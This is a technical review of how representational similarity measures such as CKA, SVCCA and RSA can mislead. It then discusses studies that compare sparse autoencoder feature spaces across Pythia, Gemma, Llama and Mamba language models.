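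Sample size also affects how stable a score is. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between vision models became stable at about 10,000 images, while a variant that depends mainly on close neighbours needed 30,000.

For 100 random pairs of decoder vectors, with 512 dimensions in one model and 768 in the other, CKA without debiasing gives a chance score of about 0.86. A comparison of that size needs debiased CKA, or at least the scores of random and shuffled matrices reported alongside the real score.

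### One point that outweighs the rest

Even with plenty of rows, the score can depend on very few of them. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, made a copy of a set of activations and moved some of the copy's points a distance c in one direction. As c grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/v × √D

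Here ρ is the share of points that moved, m is their average position in the centred original, v is the average squared length of all the points, and D is the effective number of dimensions over which the variance spreads. If D is 100 and one point of typical length out of 10,000 moves, the limit is about 0.001, even though the other points have not moved. A point far enough away accounts for nearly all of the copy's variance, so the copy's other points hardly affect the score.

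Davari and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and recorded its last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 images. They then shifted the activations for one whole class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and shifted activations quickly fell to about 0, although a single linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy. Shifting the activations for just one image also lowered CKA, but only when the shift was very large.

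They could also produce almost any pattern of scores on purpose, by retraining a network to keep its outputs while changing the CKA between its layers. The network's accuracy was 85.9% before retraining, 85.5% when retrained for high similarity between all layers and 85.4% when retrained for low similarity. In one version, the map of layer-by-layer scores had the shape of a Christmas tree. In the high-similarity network, training had moved part of one class far away from everything else, although this was not part of the training objective.

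These are mostly deliberate manipulations, and Davari and colleagues say that such manipulations may never arise in many applications. The researchers also point to a case that occurred naturally. Very large image networks had shown a block of late layers with almost identical representations, and later research traced the block to a few dominant images.

More recent work has found other ways to lower the score without changing what a network computes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA can approach zero for two networks that compute the same function when one of them holds many duplicates of some features. For example, if both networks represent the same 100 uncorrelated features with equal variance, and one repeats a single feature thousands of times, the CKA between them falls towards 1/√100, or 0.1. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent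 neural networks* (2025) derives a similar result for noise. If two wide networks carry an identical k-dimensional signal but one adds strong irrelevant noise, their CKA over P inputs is at most about √(k/P), which is 0.1 for 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs.

A low CKA is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. A simple precaution is to remove the longest few rows, or scale all rows to the same length, and recompute the score. If the score changes a lot, the longest rows mostly determined the original result.

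### Large directions and useful directions

Variance can also be concentrated in a few directions instead of a few points. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed that a similarity measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't.

The first test compared copies of BERT, an early transformer language model, that differed only in their random seed. According to PWCCA, layer 7 of one copy was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own network. CKA did better, placing the two seventh layers closer to each other than layer 7 was to layer 4 or layer 10 of the same network.

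The results reversed when Ding and colleagues deleted information. They removed the principal components of BERT's last layer one by one, starting with the smallest, and trained a simple classifier on the remaining components to predict whether a film review was positive. They counted a measure as detecting the loss once the distance between the reduced layer and the original exceeded the usual distance between models trained from different random seeds.

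| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The classifier's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%. By the time CKA showed a change larger than the one between seeds, the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

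CKA can stay close to 1 even when a large share of the variance is removed. If a representation has one direction with a variance of 100 and fifty directions with a variance of 1 each, deleting the fifty small ones removes a third of the total variance. CKA between the full and reduced versions is still √(100²/(100² + 50)), or 0.998, because it weights each direction by the square of its variance. Procrustes distance compares standard deviations, which are 10 and 1 here, so the small directions matter much more. With both matrices scaled to length 1, the squared distance is 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 2.

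Ding and colleagues also checked whether larger distances went with larger differences in performance. A perfect measure would have a rank correlation of 1 in every row, but they did not expect any measure to come close because each task tests only one ability.

| What varied between the language models | Performance measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
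| Seed and deleted components | Film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The row on misleading sentence pairs complicates the layer-matching test. These models started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in their fine-tuning seed, yet their accuracy on the pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. PWCCA, which had looked oversensitive to seeds, tracked these differences in accuracy best. A measure that treats retrained networks as identical may therefore miss real differences between them. In the last two rows, none of the measures was much use.

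Later studies have mostly ranked CKA in the middle among similarity measures. Hayne and colleagues deleted neurons from image networks and found that Procrustes and CKA tracked the effect on the outputs better than the CCA measures did, according to a survey by Klabunde and colleagues. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) reset single layers, either to their starting weights or to new random ones. Linear CKA distinguished the two treatments, but it predicted the networks' accuracy less well than activation disagreement and Jensen–Shannon divergence did. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared CKA with stitching, which joins the front of one network to the back of another and tests whether the combination works. A version of CKA computed on specially generated inputs could differ considerably from the stitching result.

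A similarity score of 0.9 is hard to interpret without knowing how much damage to the representation would lower it to 0.8. To provide that scale, Ding and colleagues delete directions from the representation until the model gets noticeably worse at some task, then report how far the score has moved.

### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Two networks can also get a high similarity score because they received the same images. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) took a trained image classifier and made two useless ones from it by adding heavy random noise to every weight. On 20 photographs, the first layers of the two useless networks had a CKA of 0.99, while those of the trained network and a version of it fine-tuned on similar images had a CKA of 0.95.

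Photographs with similar pixels remain similar after the first layer of almost any network, even a random one, so both networks share much of the same table of similarities. With only 20 rows, finite-sample bias probably raised both scores as well. Davari and colleagues found a related effect when they compared a normal classifier with one trained on random labels and an untrained one. CKA between the early layers was fairly high, though their filters looked completely different.

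A permutation test does not detect this problem. Shuffling the images for one network destroys the similarity inherited from the photographs along with any other kind, so the real score easily exceeds the shuffled ones.

Cui and colleagues correct for similarity between the raw inputs. They compute a table of these similarities, use linear regression to fit a multiple of it to each network's own similarity table, subtract that multiple, and compute CKA on what remains. This reduced the score of the two useless networks to 0.43 and that of the related pair to 0.72, so the related pair correctly scored higher.

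In a larger test, they compared an ImageNet classifier with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and counted the pairs that scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. The random networks were either noisy or had permuted weights. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA identified none of the trained pairs against the noisy networks and 28% against the permuted ones. The corrected version identified all of them against both kinds. From the fifth block on, neither version identified more than 4%, perhaps because networks trained on different photographs share mainly their early, low-level features. RSA had the same weakness, and the correction helped it less.

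Subtracting the similarity between raw inputs is harder with text, because it is not obvious how similar two tokens are before a model processes them. Repeating the comparison on models with random weights avoids this problem, since any similarity found there cannot come from training.

### A benchmark without a winner

By 2024, each popular measure had failed at least one test, but researchers had usually tested only a few measures at a time. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) applied six tests to 24 measures, using 14 architectures and seven datasets from language, vision and graphs. Two tests check whether models with lower similarity scores differ more in accuracy or in their individual predictions. Three others use groups of models with a known difference in training, such as the share of random labels, and check whether models from the same group score higher than models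 from different groups. The last checks whether similarity falls as the distance between layers grows.

CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which compares lists of nearest neighbours, did best for vision. Procrustes was always in the better half, while RSA and SVCCA did not stand out. The results for BERT on film reviews show how little a first place guarantees:

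| Test | CKA | SVCCA | PWCCA | RSA | Procrustes | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.33 | −0.23 | −0.14 | 0.17 |
| Difference in predictions | 0.48 | 0.47 | −0.32 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Shortcuts in the data | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Altered training data | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
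| Distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Higher values are better in every row. The first two rows and the last row are rank correlations, and the others measure how well the scores separate the groups. PWCCA orders the layers perfectly but has the wrong sign for predictions. CKA has no useful relation to accuracy here.

How researchers prepare the data can matter as much as which measure they choose. The benchmark includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether the researchers first scale each matrix to length 1. On the random-label test for BERT, the scaled version scores 0.49 and the unscaled one 0.86, presumably because the size of the activations depends on how much a model had to memorise.

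The benchmark is a limited guide for SAE work. Most of its tests use only the last hidden layer of classifiers, and the rows are always inputs, so it does not show which measure works best when the rows are decoder vectors. Klabunde and colleagues recommend choosing a measure to suit the task, and Davari and colleagues had earlier advised using more than one. When two measures disagree, the useful next step is to find the property that one of them does not account for, such as the variance of each direction, and examine it directly.

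### Convergence after calibration

The largest claim based on these scores is that models become more alike as they become more capable. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, from February 2026, repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison of language and vision models, adding a correction for chance. It compared 204 pairs of models on 1,024 matched images and texts, and took the highest score over all combinations of layers for each model pair.

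Better language models are usually wider and deeper, which inflates their uncorrected scores. By Murphy and colleagues' approximation, the chance score with a 1,024-dimensional vision model rises from 0.50 to 0.67 as the language model grows from 1,024 to 8,192 dimensions. (This assumes equal variance in every direction, so real values would be lower.) Depth raises the chance score further because the search covers more layers. Scores based on shared neighbours hardly have this problem. With ten neighbours among 1,024 items, two unrelated models share about 1% of their neighbours, whatever their width.

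The study measured how closely each score followed the language models' ability, before and after calibration against shuffled data:

| Measure | Correlation with ability, uncorrected | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

SVCCA also lost its trend. Comparisons of language models with video models gave similar results, with a clear trend in shared neighbours only for the larger video models. The evidence that whole representations converge is therefore much weaker now, but the evidence for shared neighbourhoods has held up. The models agree on which items are neighbours, but they do not seem to agree on how far apart those neighbours are, since a version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no alignment after calibration.

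A correlation of 0.45 is still above zero, and *From Plato to Aristotle* objects that the calibration can distort comparisons between models of different sizes. The contrast between global and local scores is also hard to interpret because, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* points out, the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. CKA uses the sizes of inner products, while the neighbour score uses only the identities of the neighbours. CKA's trend could therefore disappear because these sizes differ between models, even if the models arrange the data in broadly the same way.

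For SAEs, calibration has to include the step that pairs the features. Searching for each feature's most correlated partner can produce some similarity by itself, just as a search over layers does. To include this effect in the null distribution, researchers need to shuffle the activations and then repeat the search, because shuffling the finished pairs leaves it out.

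## The first comparison of feature spaces across language models

Lan and colleagues posted their study in October 2024 and revised it three times, most recently in May 2025. They knew of only one earlier quantitative comparison, by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic in 2023, which matched individual SAE features between two one-layer models but did not examine how the features were arranged. Lan and colleagues compared the arrangement of features across models with many layers. They titled an earlier version *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, but the current title refers only to quantifying universality.

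The hypothesis of analogous feature universality depends on a distinction between correlated and analogous features. Two features are correlated if they fire on the same tokens, and analogous if the spaces around them are also similar. Suppose two models each have features for "king", "queen" and "storm". The features are correlated if each fires on the same word in both models. They are analogous only if the distances between features within each model also agree, for example if "king" is closer to "queen" than to "storm" in both. Lan and colleagues note that there is no standard definition of analogous features. They suggest, roughly, that a map between the two spaces should carry each relation in the first to the corresponding relation in the second.

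Such a map between feature spaces might let people reuse one model's steering vectors in another. A steering vector is a direction that people add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The hypothesis is more modest than that of Huh and colleagues, because it does not include the claim that models are converging as they improve.

### From two dictionaries to a list of pairs

The team runs the same passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, through both models and records every feature's activation at every token. The sample is small, at 30,000 tokens for the Pythia models and 22,500 for most of the Gemma comparisons. The team then correlates each feature of one SAE with each feature of the other, which makes about 1.07 billion correlations when both SAEs have 32,768 features.

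Each feature of the first SAE then takes as its partner the feature of the second with which it correlates most. Here is an invented example with three features in each SAE:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The rule pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. It pairs A3 with B2, even though their correlation is only 0.05, because every feature must get a partner. The result also depends on the direction of matching. Finding a partner for each feature of B instead pairs B1 with A1, and both B2 and B3 with A2. The team saw this asymmetry when swapping the roles of the two Pythia models changed the scores.

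Most pairs never reach the similarity measures. Lan and colleagues remove a pair in any of these cases:

- One of the features has a punctuation mark, a space, a line break or a padding token among the tokens of its five strongest activations.
- The two features have no token in common among their five strongest activations.
- Several features chose the same partner.
- The correlation is below 0.1.

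The punctuation rule is needed because a model can gather information about a whole phrase at the punctuation mark that ends it. One feature might fire on the exclamation mark in "I am BOB!" because of the name, and another on the mark in "that cat ate!" because of the food. On a small sample, their activations could correlate well enough for them to be paired, although they represent different things. The team also considers a simpler explanation, that the sample has too little variety to show what some features respond to. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 fires only about three times in 30,000 tokens.

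Many-to-one pairs make it harder to compare the geometry of the two spaces. If ten features spread out in one space all have the same partner in the other, the second matrix contains ten copies of a single vector, and no similarity measure can recover the spread. Removing such pairs usually raised the score slightly, though it lowered the score slightly for a few layer pairs. The one large change was in SVCCA between layer 2 of Pythia-70m and layer 3 of Pythia-160m, which rose from 0.03 to 0.35.

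The team then computes SVCCA and RSA on the decoder vectors of the remaining pairs and compares the scores with those of 100 random pairings.

The number of feature pairs left after filtering depends on which layers are compared. For the two Pythia models, it ranges from 1,880 to 7,553 out of 32,768 and averages 13%. For Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, it ranges from 1,266 to 4,650 out of 16,384 and averages 18%. The one-to-one rule accounts for much of the loss. Between layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 1 of Pythia-160m, 26,578 pairs passed the punctuation filter, but only 5,853 were one-to-one. A typical whole-layer score therefore uses 10% to 30% of the features.

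### Which models the method can compare

The pairing compares activations token by token, so both models must have the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The study therefore compared models within a single family.

The two main comparisons cover many layers. The first compares Pythia-70m (6 layers, 512 dimensions) with Pythia-160m (12 layers, 768 dimensions), using SAEs from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models. The second compares Gemma-1-2B (18 layers, 2,048 dimensions) with Gemma-2-2B (26 layers, 2,304 dimensions). The Gemma SAEs each have 16,384 features, and those for Gemma-1-2B were available at only five layers.

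Smaller comparisons pair Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B, Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B, and two Gemma models with the versions Google fine-tuned to follow instructions.

The models in each pair are closely related. EleutherAI trained the Pythia models on the same text, and an instruct model starts with the weights of its base model. High scores could therefore come from a general tendency of language models or from a shared developer, data or weights. The team lists the shared tokenizer and the small supply of public SAEs for large models among the study's limitations, and leaves open whether the findings extend to SAEs trained on more varied or specialised material.

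### Scores by layer and by model

In both main comparisons, the middle layers match best. Gemma-1-2B's last layer, layer 17, is more similar to the later layers of Gemma-2-2B than to the earlier ones. Layer 0 has no statistically significant similarity to any layer of the other model, including layer 0. For nearly every other layer pair, the p-value for SVCCA is at most 0.01, which is about the lowest value that 100 shuffles can give. RSA scores are also significant for many of the same pairs, but they are much lower.

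Lan and colleagues suggest that early layers have too little conceptual content to match, and that late layers are too specialised. They point out that other researchers found the most effective steering vectors in middle layers as well.

A shortage of matched features does not explain the low scores of the early layers. Layer 2 of Gemma-2-2B has very low similarity scores with layer 10 of Gemma-1-2B, yet it has more surviving pairs with that layer (3,874) than layer 14 does (3,524). In the Pythia comparison, too, the first model's layer 1 and the second model's layer 1 share more pairs than any other combination of layers. In such cases the models have many features that fire on the same tokens but arrange them differently, so shared features do not imply a shared geometry. A high average correlation within the pairs does not guarantee a high score either. The team mentions that a set of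 pairs with an average correlation of about 0.6 can have an SVCCA of 0.03, which is good evidence that the measures capture something other than the quality of the matches.

The highest scores between models of different sizes come from the Gemma 2 family. Layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B have an SVCCA of 0.70 and an RSA of 0.195. Random pairings of the same features average 0.009 for SVCCA and 0.0004 for RSA. Both scores are far above chance, but an RSA of 0.195 is still low. At that value, one model's ranking of distances would account for only about 4% of the variation in the other's.

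The base and instruct versions of Gemma-1-2B give context for these numbers. At layer 12 they have an SVCCA of 0.84 and an RSA of 0.25, with about half of the pairs remaining after filtering. Fine-tuning changes a model far less than training a new one, so these two feature spaces should be about as similar as any in the study. Compared with their RSA of 0.25, 0.195 between a small model and a much larger one is relatively high. Their low RSA also suggests that something besides the difference between the models lowers the score, and the obvious candidate is the training of the SAEs.

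Comparing Gemma-2-9B with its instruct version led to a similar conclusion. Between 16% and 34% of feature pairs remained after filtering at the three layers with public SAEs. SVCCA scores were higher for layers closer in depth, while RSA scores were low except between matching layers.

The Llama result is harder to explain. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B are successive releases of the same size, but at layer 25 their SVCCA is only 0.3, and 7% of pairs remain after filtering. If the score mainly reflected how closely two models are related, this pair should score higher than Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The low score may be due to the layer, since layer 25 is late in these models and late layers also scored lower in the other comparisons. But the SAEs may also differ in quality more than the models do, and results from a single layer are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

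### Seeds, dictionary sizes and training data

To find out how much depends on the SAEs, Lan and colleagues trained their own. Each saw 100 million tokens of RedPajama, an open collection of training text, compared with the 8.2 billion tokens that EleutherAI used for its Pythia SAEs. The team then compared SAEs on Pythia-70m that differed in one or more respects. The first four rows all concern the trained model:

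| SAEs compared | Pairs kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Different seeds | about 2–4% | mean same-layer SVCCA of 0.376 |
| 16k and 32k features | 3.5% | no clear effect of size |
| 32k and 64k features | 3.9% | no clear effect of size |
| The team's own and EleutherAI's | 4.6% | some similarity at layers 1, 3 and 5, almost none at 2 and 4 |
| Trained model and randomised model | 1% | very low SVCCA and RSA |

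The seed comparison matters most for interpreting the other results. As a check on the method, the team compared SAEs with themselves and got scores of 0.99 to 1 for matching layers. Changing only the seed reduced the average to 0.376. The model, activations and training text were the same, so the entire drop comes from the SAEs and the pairing. Yet SAEs on two different Gemma models reached 0.70. The scores therefore cannot measure distance between models, at least not without a comparison of retrained SAEs of the same quality on each model.

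A second seed experiment gave very different results. The team trained two SAEs with 16,384 features on a one-layer model that had been trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. With many-to-one pairs allowed, SVCCA was 0.73. It rose to 0.94 when the team removed features that fired on full stops and padding, while random pairings averaged 0.004. Removing features that fired on seven randomly chosen tokens left the score at 0.73, so the gain came from the choice of tokens, not just from having fewer features.

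Both SAEs were trained on the same model, so the team could also pair features by the angle between their decoder vectors, without using any text. The average cosine was 0.9, each feature had a different partner, and SVCCA was 0.92. The two seeds therefore produced nearly the same dictionary in this small model. It is unclear why Pythia-70m differs so much. Its SAEs were trained on more varied text, and the short training may have left them further from a stable solution. The share of pairs included in the score also differs, from a few per cent for Pythia-70m to 80% for TinyStories in the comparison where the team reports 13,073 remaining pairs.

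The results on training data do not isolate the effect of the data. EleutherAI's SAEs were trained on a different dataset, the Pile, but also on 82 times as many tokens and on passages about eight times as long, with a TopK limit of 16 active features instead of 32. In a better-matched comparison, SAEs trained on 100 million tokens each of OpenWebText and RedPajama were also similar at some layers and not at others. Lan and colleagues conclude that SAEs depend heavily on their dataset. Later studies may well confirm this, but retraining on identical data alone lowered the average to 0.376, so any effect of the dataset would have to be a drop below that.

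Dictionary size had no consistent effect between models either. The team compared 24k-feature SAEs on Pythia-160m with 16k-feature SAEs on Pythia-70m, then 49k-feature SAEs with 32k-feature SAEs on the same two models. In both comparisons, SVCCA was moderately high for some layers and RSA was very low throughout.

By contrast, with the SAEs fixed, the sample of text used for pairing made little difference to the scores. Tripling the sample to 90,000 tokens gave similar scores for the Pythia models, apart from an outlier at layer 3, and replacing OpenWebText with RedPajama lowered most of them slightly.

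Lan and colleagues tentatively conclude that language models share features in the weak sense and that SAEs can capture both the features and their relations, but not consistently. Many parts of the feature spaces they compared were dissimilar, which they say may reflect a failure of the SAEs rather than a difference between the models.

That is a reasonable position, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because high scores count in its favour while low scores count against the SAEs. It would help to decide in advance which SAEs are good enough, but the usual quality measures do not seem adequate for this. The team's SAEs on Pythia-70m explained 70% to 82% of the variance in the activations, and the team described their reconstruction and sparsity as good. It judged that these SAEs captured features poorly only after they kept 2% to 4% of pairs, against 20% to 30% for the public SAEs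 by the team's estimate. A measure of quality that does not depend on agreement with other SAEs would make low scores informative.

### What SAEs find in random transformers

The last row of the table addresses a challenge raised by *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), which trained SAEs on untrained transformers. If features from an untrained model look as meaningful as those from a trained one, meaningful-looking features are weak evidence of what a model learned in training. The same concern applies to similarity scores, because two SAEs might share features that come from the text rather than from either model.

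The experiment used five sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in several versions:

- the trained model;
- a model with random numbers in place of all its weights, drawn to have the same mean and variance as each original weight matrix;
- a model randomised in the same way except for its embeddings, the table that gives each token its starting vector, and the matching table at the output;
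- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent meaning.

Heap and colleagues then took 100 features from each SAE and scored them automatically. The language model Llama 3.1 70B read passages on which a feature fired and wrote a short explanation of the feature. The same model then read passages with certain tokens marked and judged, from the explanation alone, whether the feature fired on those tokens. A good score means the explanation predicts where the feature fires.

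Features from the random transformers scored about as well as those from the trained ones in many settings, and both scored far better than the control. The gap between trained and random was wider in small models such as Pythia-70m. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar. The pattern held for SAEs trained on ten times as much data, and for dictionaries with 16 to 128 features per dimension.

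The features themselves differed, however. In a random version of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, a feature at layer 20 fired on the letters "Stark", whether in the name of a town (Starkville), a company (Stark Raving Solutions) or a film character (Tony Stark). In the trained model, a feature at layer 8 fired on words related to economic development. A feature that fires on particular letters is easy to explain, and the explanation is easy to check, so a random model can get a high average score without any abstract features.

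To measure the difference, the team looked at how each feature's activation was spread over the vocabulary. If pₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, the entropy of the spread is

H = −(sum of pₜ log₂ pₜ over all tokens)

A feature that fires only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0, while one that divides its activation evenly among eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Only the trained models had features that were both spread over many tokens and well described by their explanations.

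Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs fail on trained models. Their first version was called *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title puts the blame on the metrics. They also offer an explanation of how random weights can leave interpretable features in place. Suppose the activation entering a layer is a sparse combination of vectors, hD in the notation used earlier, and the layer multiplies it by a random matrix W. The result is

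(hD)W = h(DW)

The code h is unchanged, so the same few features are active on the same tokens. Only their decoder vectors change, from the rows of D to the rows of DW. Real layers are not linear, but in small experiments a random network with one hidden layer seemed to preserve this sparsity or even increase it. The team does not determine which of the two effects matters more in a transformer.

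### The randomised control and the missing comparison

Lan and colleagues responded to this result with a control in which they randomised Pythia-70m except for its embeddings. They trained SAEs on the randomised model with 100 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained in the same way on the original model. The SAEs on the randomised model explained 71% of the variance on average, close to the 75% for the trained model. But SVCCA and RSA scores were very low, even between matching layers, and only 1% of pairs remained. They concluded that their method detects the computational structure of trained models and not merely the sparsity of text.

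The control does show that two SAEs can read the same text and reconstruct it about equally well without getting a high score. Shared embeddings do not guarantee a high score either, since the trained and randomised models had the same embedding table.

It is weaker evidence for the team's conclusion, because it compares a trained model with a random one. Answering the challenge requires comparing two random models. If SAEs on random transformers mostly find single-token features, then two random transformers should both have a feature for "Stark", a feature for "tasks" and so on. These features would fire on the same tokens, correlate strongly and share their top tokens, which is what the filters select for. A trained model has many features of other kinds, particularly in later layers, so it would match a random model poorly even if two random models matched each other well.

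The equation above shows that their geometry could match as well. Suppose two networks start from the same vectors D and multiply them by different random matrices, W₁ and W₂. A random matrix with independent entries roughly preserves the angles between any given vectors. With 512 output dimensions, the cosine between two perpendicular vectors typically changes by about 0.04. The rows of DW₁ and DW₂ would therefore have nearly the same arrangement, up to rotation, even though neither network had learned anything. The two noise-filled image classifiers that Cui and colleagues compared had nearly identical first layers for a similar reason.

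Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m have different embeddings, but the embeddings may have similar geometry because both models learned them from the same text. This suggests running the comparison of random models twice. In the first run, each model would keep its trained embeddings, and a high score would mean that much of the similarity is already present in the embedding tables. In the second, the embeddings would be random too. Single-token features would still match across the models, but their decoder vectors would start out in unrelated directions, so SVCCA and RSA scores should be close to chance. A high score in this run would suggest either a fault in the method or similarity that the random layers produce by mixing in the surrounding words.

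SAE quality also affects how many pairs survive, so the 1% that survived in the control is better compared with the team's other SAEs than with the public Pythia SAEs, which averaged 13%. The team's SAEs kept only 2% to 4% of pairs even when both came from trained models. Randomising the model therefore cut the number of usable pairs by a factor of two to four, to roughly 330 out of 32,768. The fairest reference for the similarity scores is the seed experiment, which used SAEs with the same training budget and averaged 0.376. The control scored well below that, so randomising the model has an effect beyond that of retraining the SAE. It is unknown how large the effect would be with SAEs trained on billions of tokens.

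The choice of model may also have made the control easier to pass. Pythia-70m is the smallest model that Heap and colleagues studied, and they found the widest gap between trained and random versions in the small models. A randomised Gemma-2-2B would be a harder and more relevant test, because the highest scores between models of different sizes come from that family.

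## Follow-up comparisons across model sizes, architectures and languages

Lan and colleagues compared transformers within single model families. The first follow-up was similar to the original study, but later ones compared models that differ more in architecture and language.

### Gemma 2 at two sizes

In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) compared Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B, using pretrained SAEs for both. They present the comparison across a fourfold difference in size as new, but the revised version of Lan and colleagues' study includes the same two models. Most of their method is also the same as Lan and colleagues'.

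Son and colleagues mainly change the pairing rule. They pair the two features with the highest correlation, set both aside and repeat until one SAE has no features left. In the invented example with three features in each SAE, this pairs A1 with B1 (correlation 0.90), A2 with B2 (0.30) and A3 with B3 (0.01). No feature gets two partners, but the last pairs are made from whatever features remain, even if they barely correlate.

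| Study and pairing | Best SVCCA | Best RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues, filtered pairs | 0.70 | 0.195 |
| Son and colleagues, one-to-one | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Son and colleagues, many-to-one | 0.69 | about 0.20 |

Middle layers again match best. Early layers have an SVCCA of about 0.35, and the last layer of the larger model averages 0.37. However, pairing that last layer with layer 22 of the smaller model gives the highest average activation correlation of any pair, at 0.70. As in the earlier study, features can fire on the same tokens without having the same geometry. Son and colleagues also found that the many-to-one scores barely changed over five runs, but every run used the same SAEs, so this doesn't show whether the scores would stay stable if the SAEs were retrained.

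Son and colleagues also looked at groups of features that respond to one concept, such as emotions or time. They merged two groups at a time and compared each merged set between the models. Emotions with time had an SVCCA of 0.62, and nature with people 0.63, against 0.13 and 0.17 for shuffled pairs. Countries with people had only 0.03. The team suggests that the models rarely group countries and people together in training, which seems unlikely. The layers also differed, since the two high scores come from layer 10 of both models and the low one from layers 10 and 19. The low score's p-value of 0.02 is also puzzling, because the shuffled pairs averaged 0.13. If only 2% of shuffles had reached 0.03, their average could not have exceeded 0.05.

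A further experiment joined words for two concepts into phrases such as "happy child". Limited resources restricted it to one combination, emotions and time. SVCCA between layer 6 of the smaller model and layers 2 and 10 of the larger was 0.27 and 0.53 respectively, compared with 0.02 for shuffled pairs. Either concept alone scored much lower in early layers, so Son and colleagues infer that these layers represent phrases more than single tokens. But SVCCA for shuffled pairs falls as the number of pairs grows, and 0.02 is typical of their whole-layer comparisons, so the phrases may simply have selected many more features, including some that have little to do with emotions or time.

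This replication is useful because a second team got nearly the same scores with a different pairing rule. But the team did not test a new model family, retrain the SAEs or use a new similarity measure, so the result is not independent evidence for shared feature spaces.

### A transformer and a state space model

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, a state space model. Mamba has no attention and instead carries information forward in a state that it updates at each token. Both models were trained on the Pile dataset and use the same tokenizer. The team trained an SAE with 24,576 features after each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24.

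One study ran a million tokens through a Pythia model and a Mamba model. For each Pythia feature, it searched about 590,000 features across all the Mamba SAEs for the one with the most correlated activations. These best correlations averaged 0.68. They exceeded 0.7 for more than 55% of Pythia's features and 0.95 for more than 25%.

A search over so many candidates always finds some matches, so the team repeated it with random SAEs of the same size and sparsity. They estimate that the average for random SAEs exceeds 0.196 less than 1% of the time. Matching the models' neurons gave an average of only 0.29.

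Wang and colleagues also measured how well features match when the differences are smaller. They looked for matching features in a second Pythia trained from a different seed, and in a second set of SAEs trained on the first Pythia.

| Setting | New SAEs, same transformer | Second transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.806 | 0.725 | 0.681 |
| TopK SAEs | 0.726 | 0.680 | 0.643 |
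| Dictionaries twice as large | 0.795 | 0.733 | 0.701 |
| Code as the input text | 0.806 | 0.782 | 0.745 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.878 | 0.847 | 0.792 |

In the main experiment, retraining only the SAEs lowers the average from 1 to 0.81. Retraining the transformer as well costs another 0.08, and switching to Mamba a further 0.04. In every row, the SAEs account for more of the mismatch than the architecture does. (At 2.8 billion parameters, the second transformer is a different release of Pythia, so more than the seed may have changed.)

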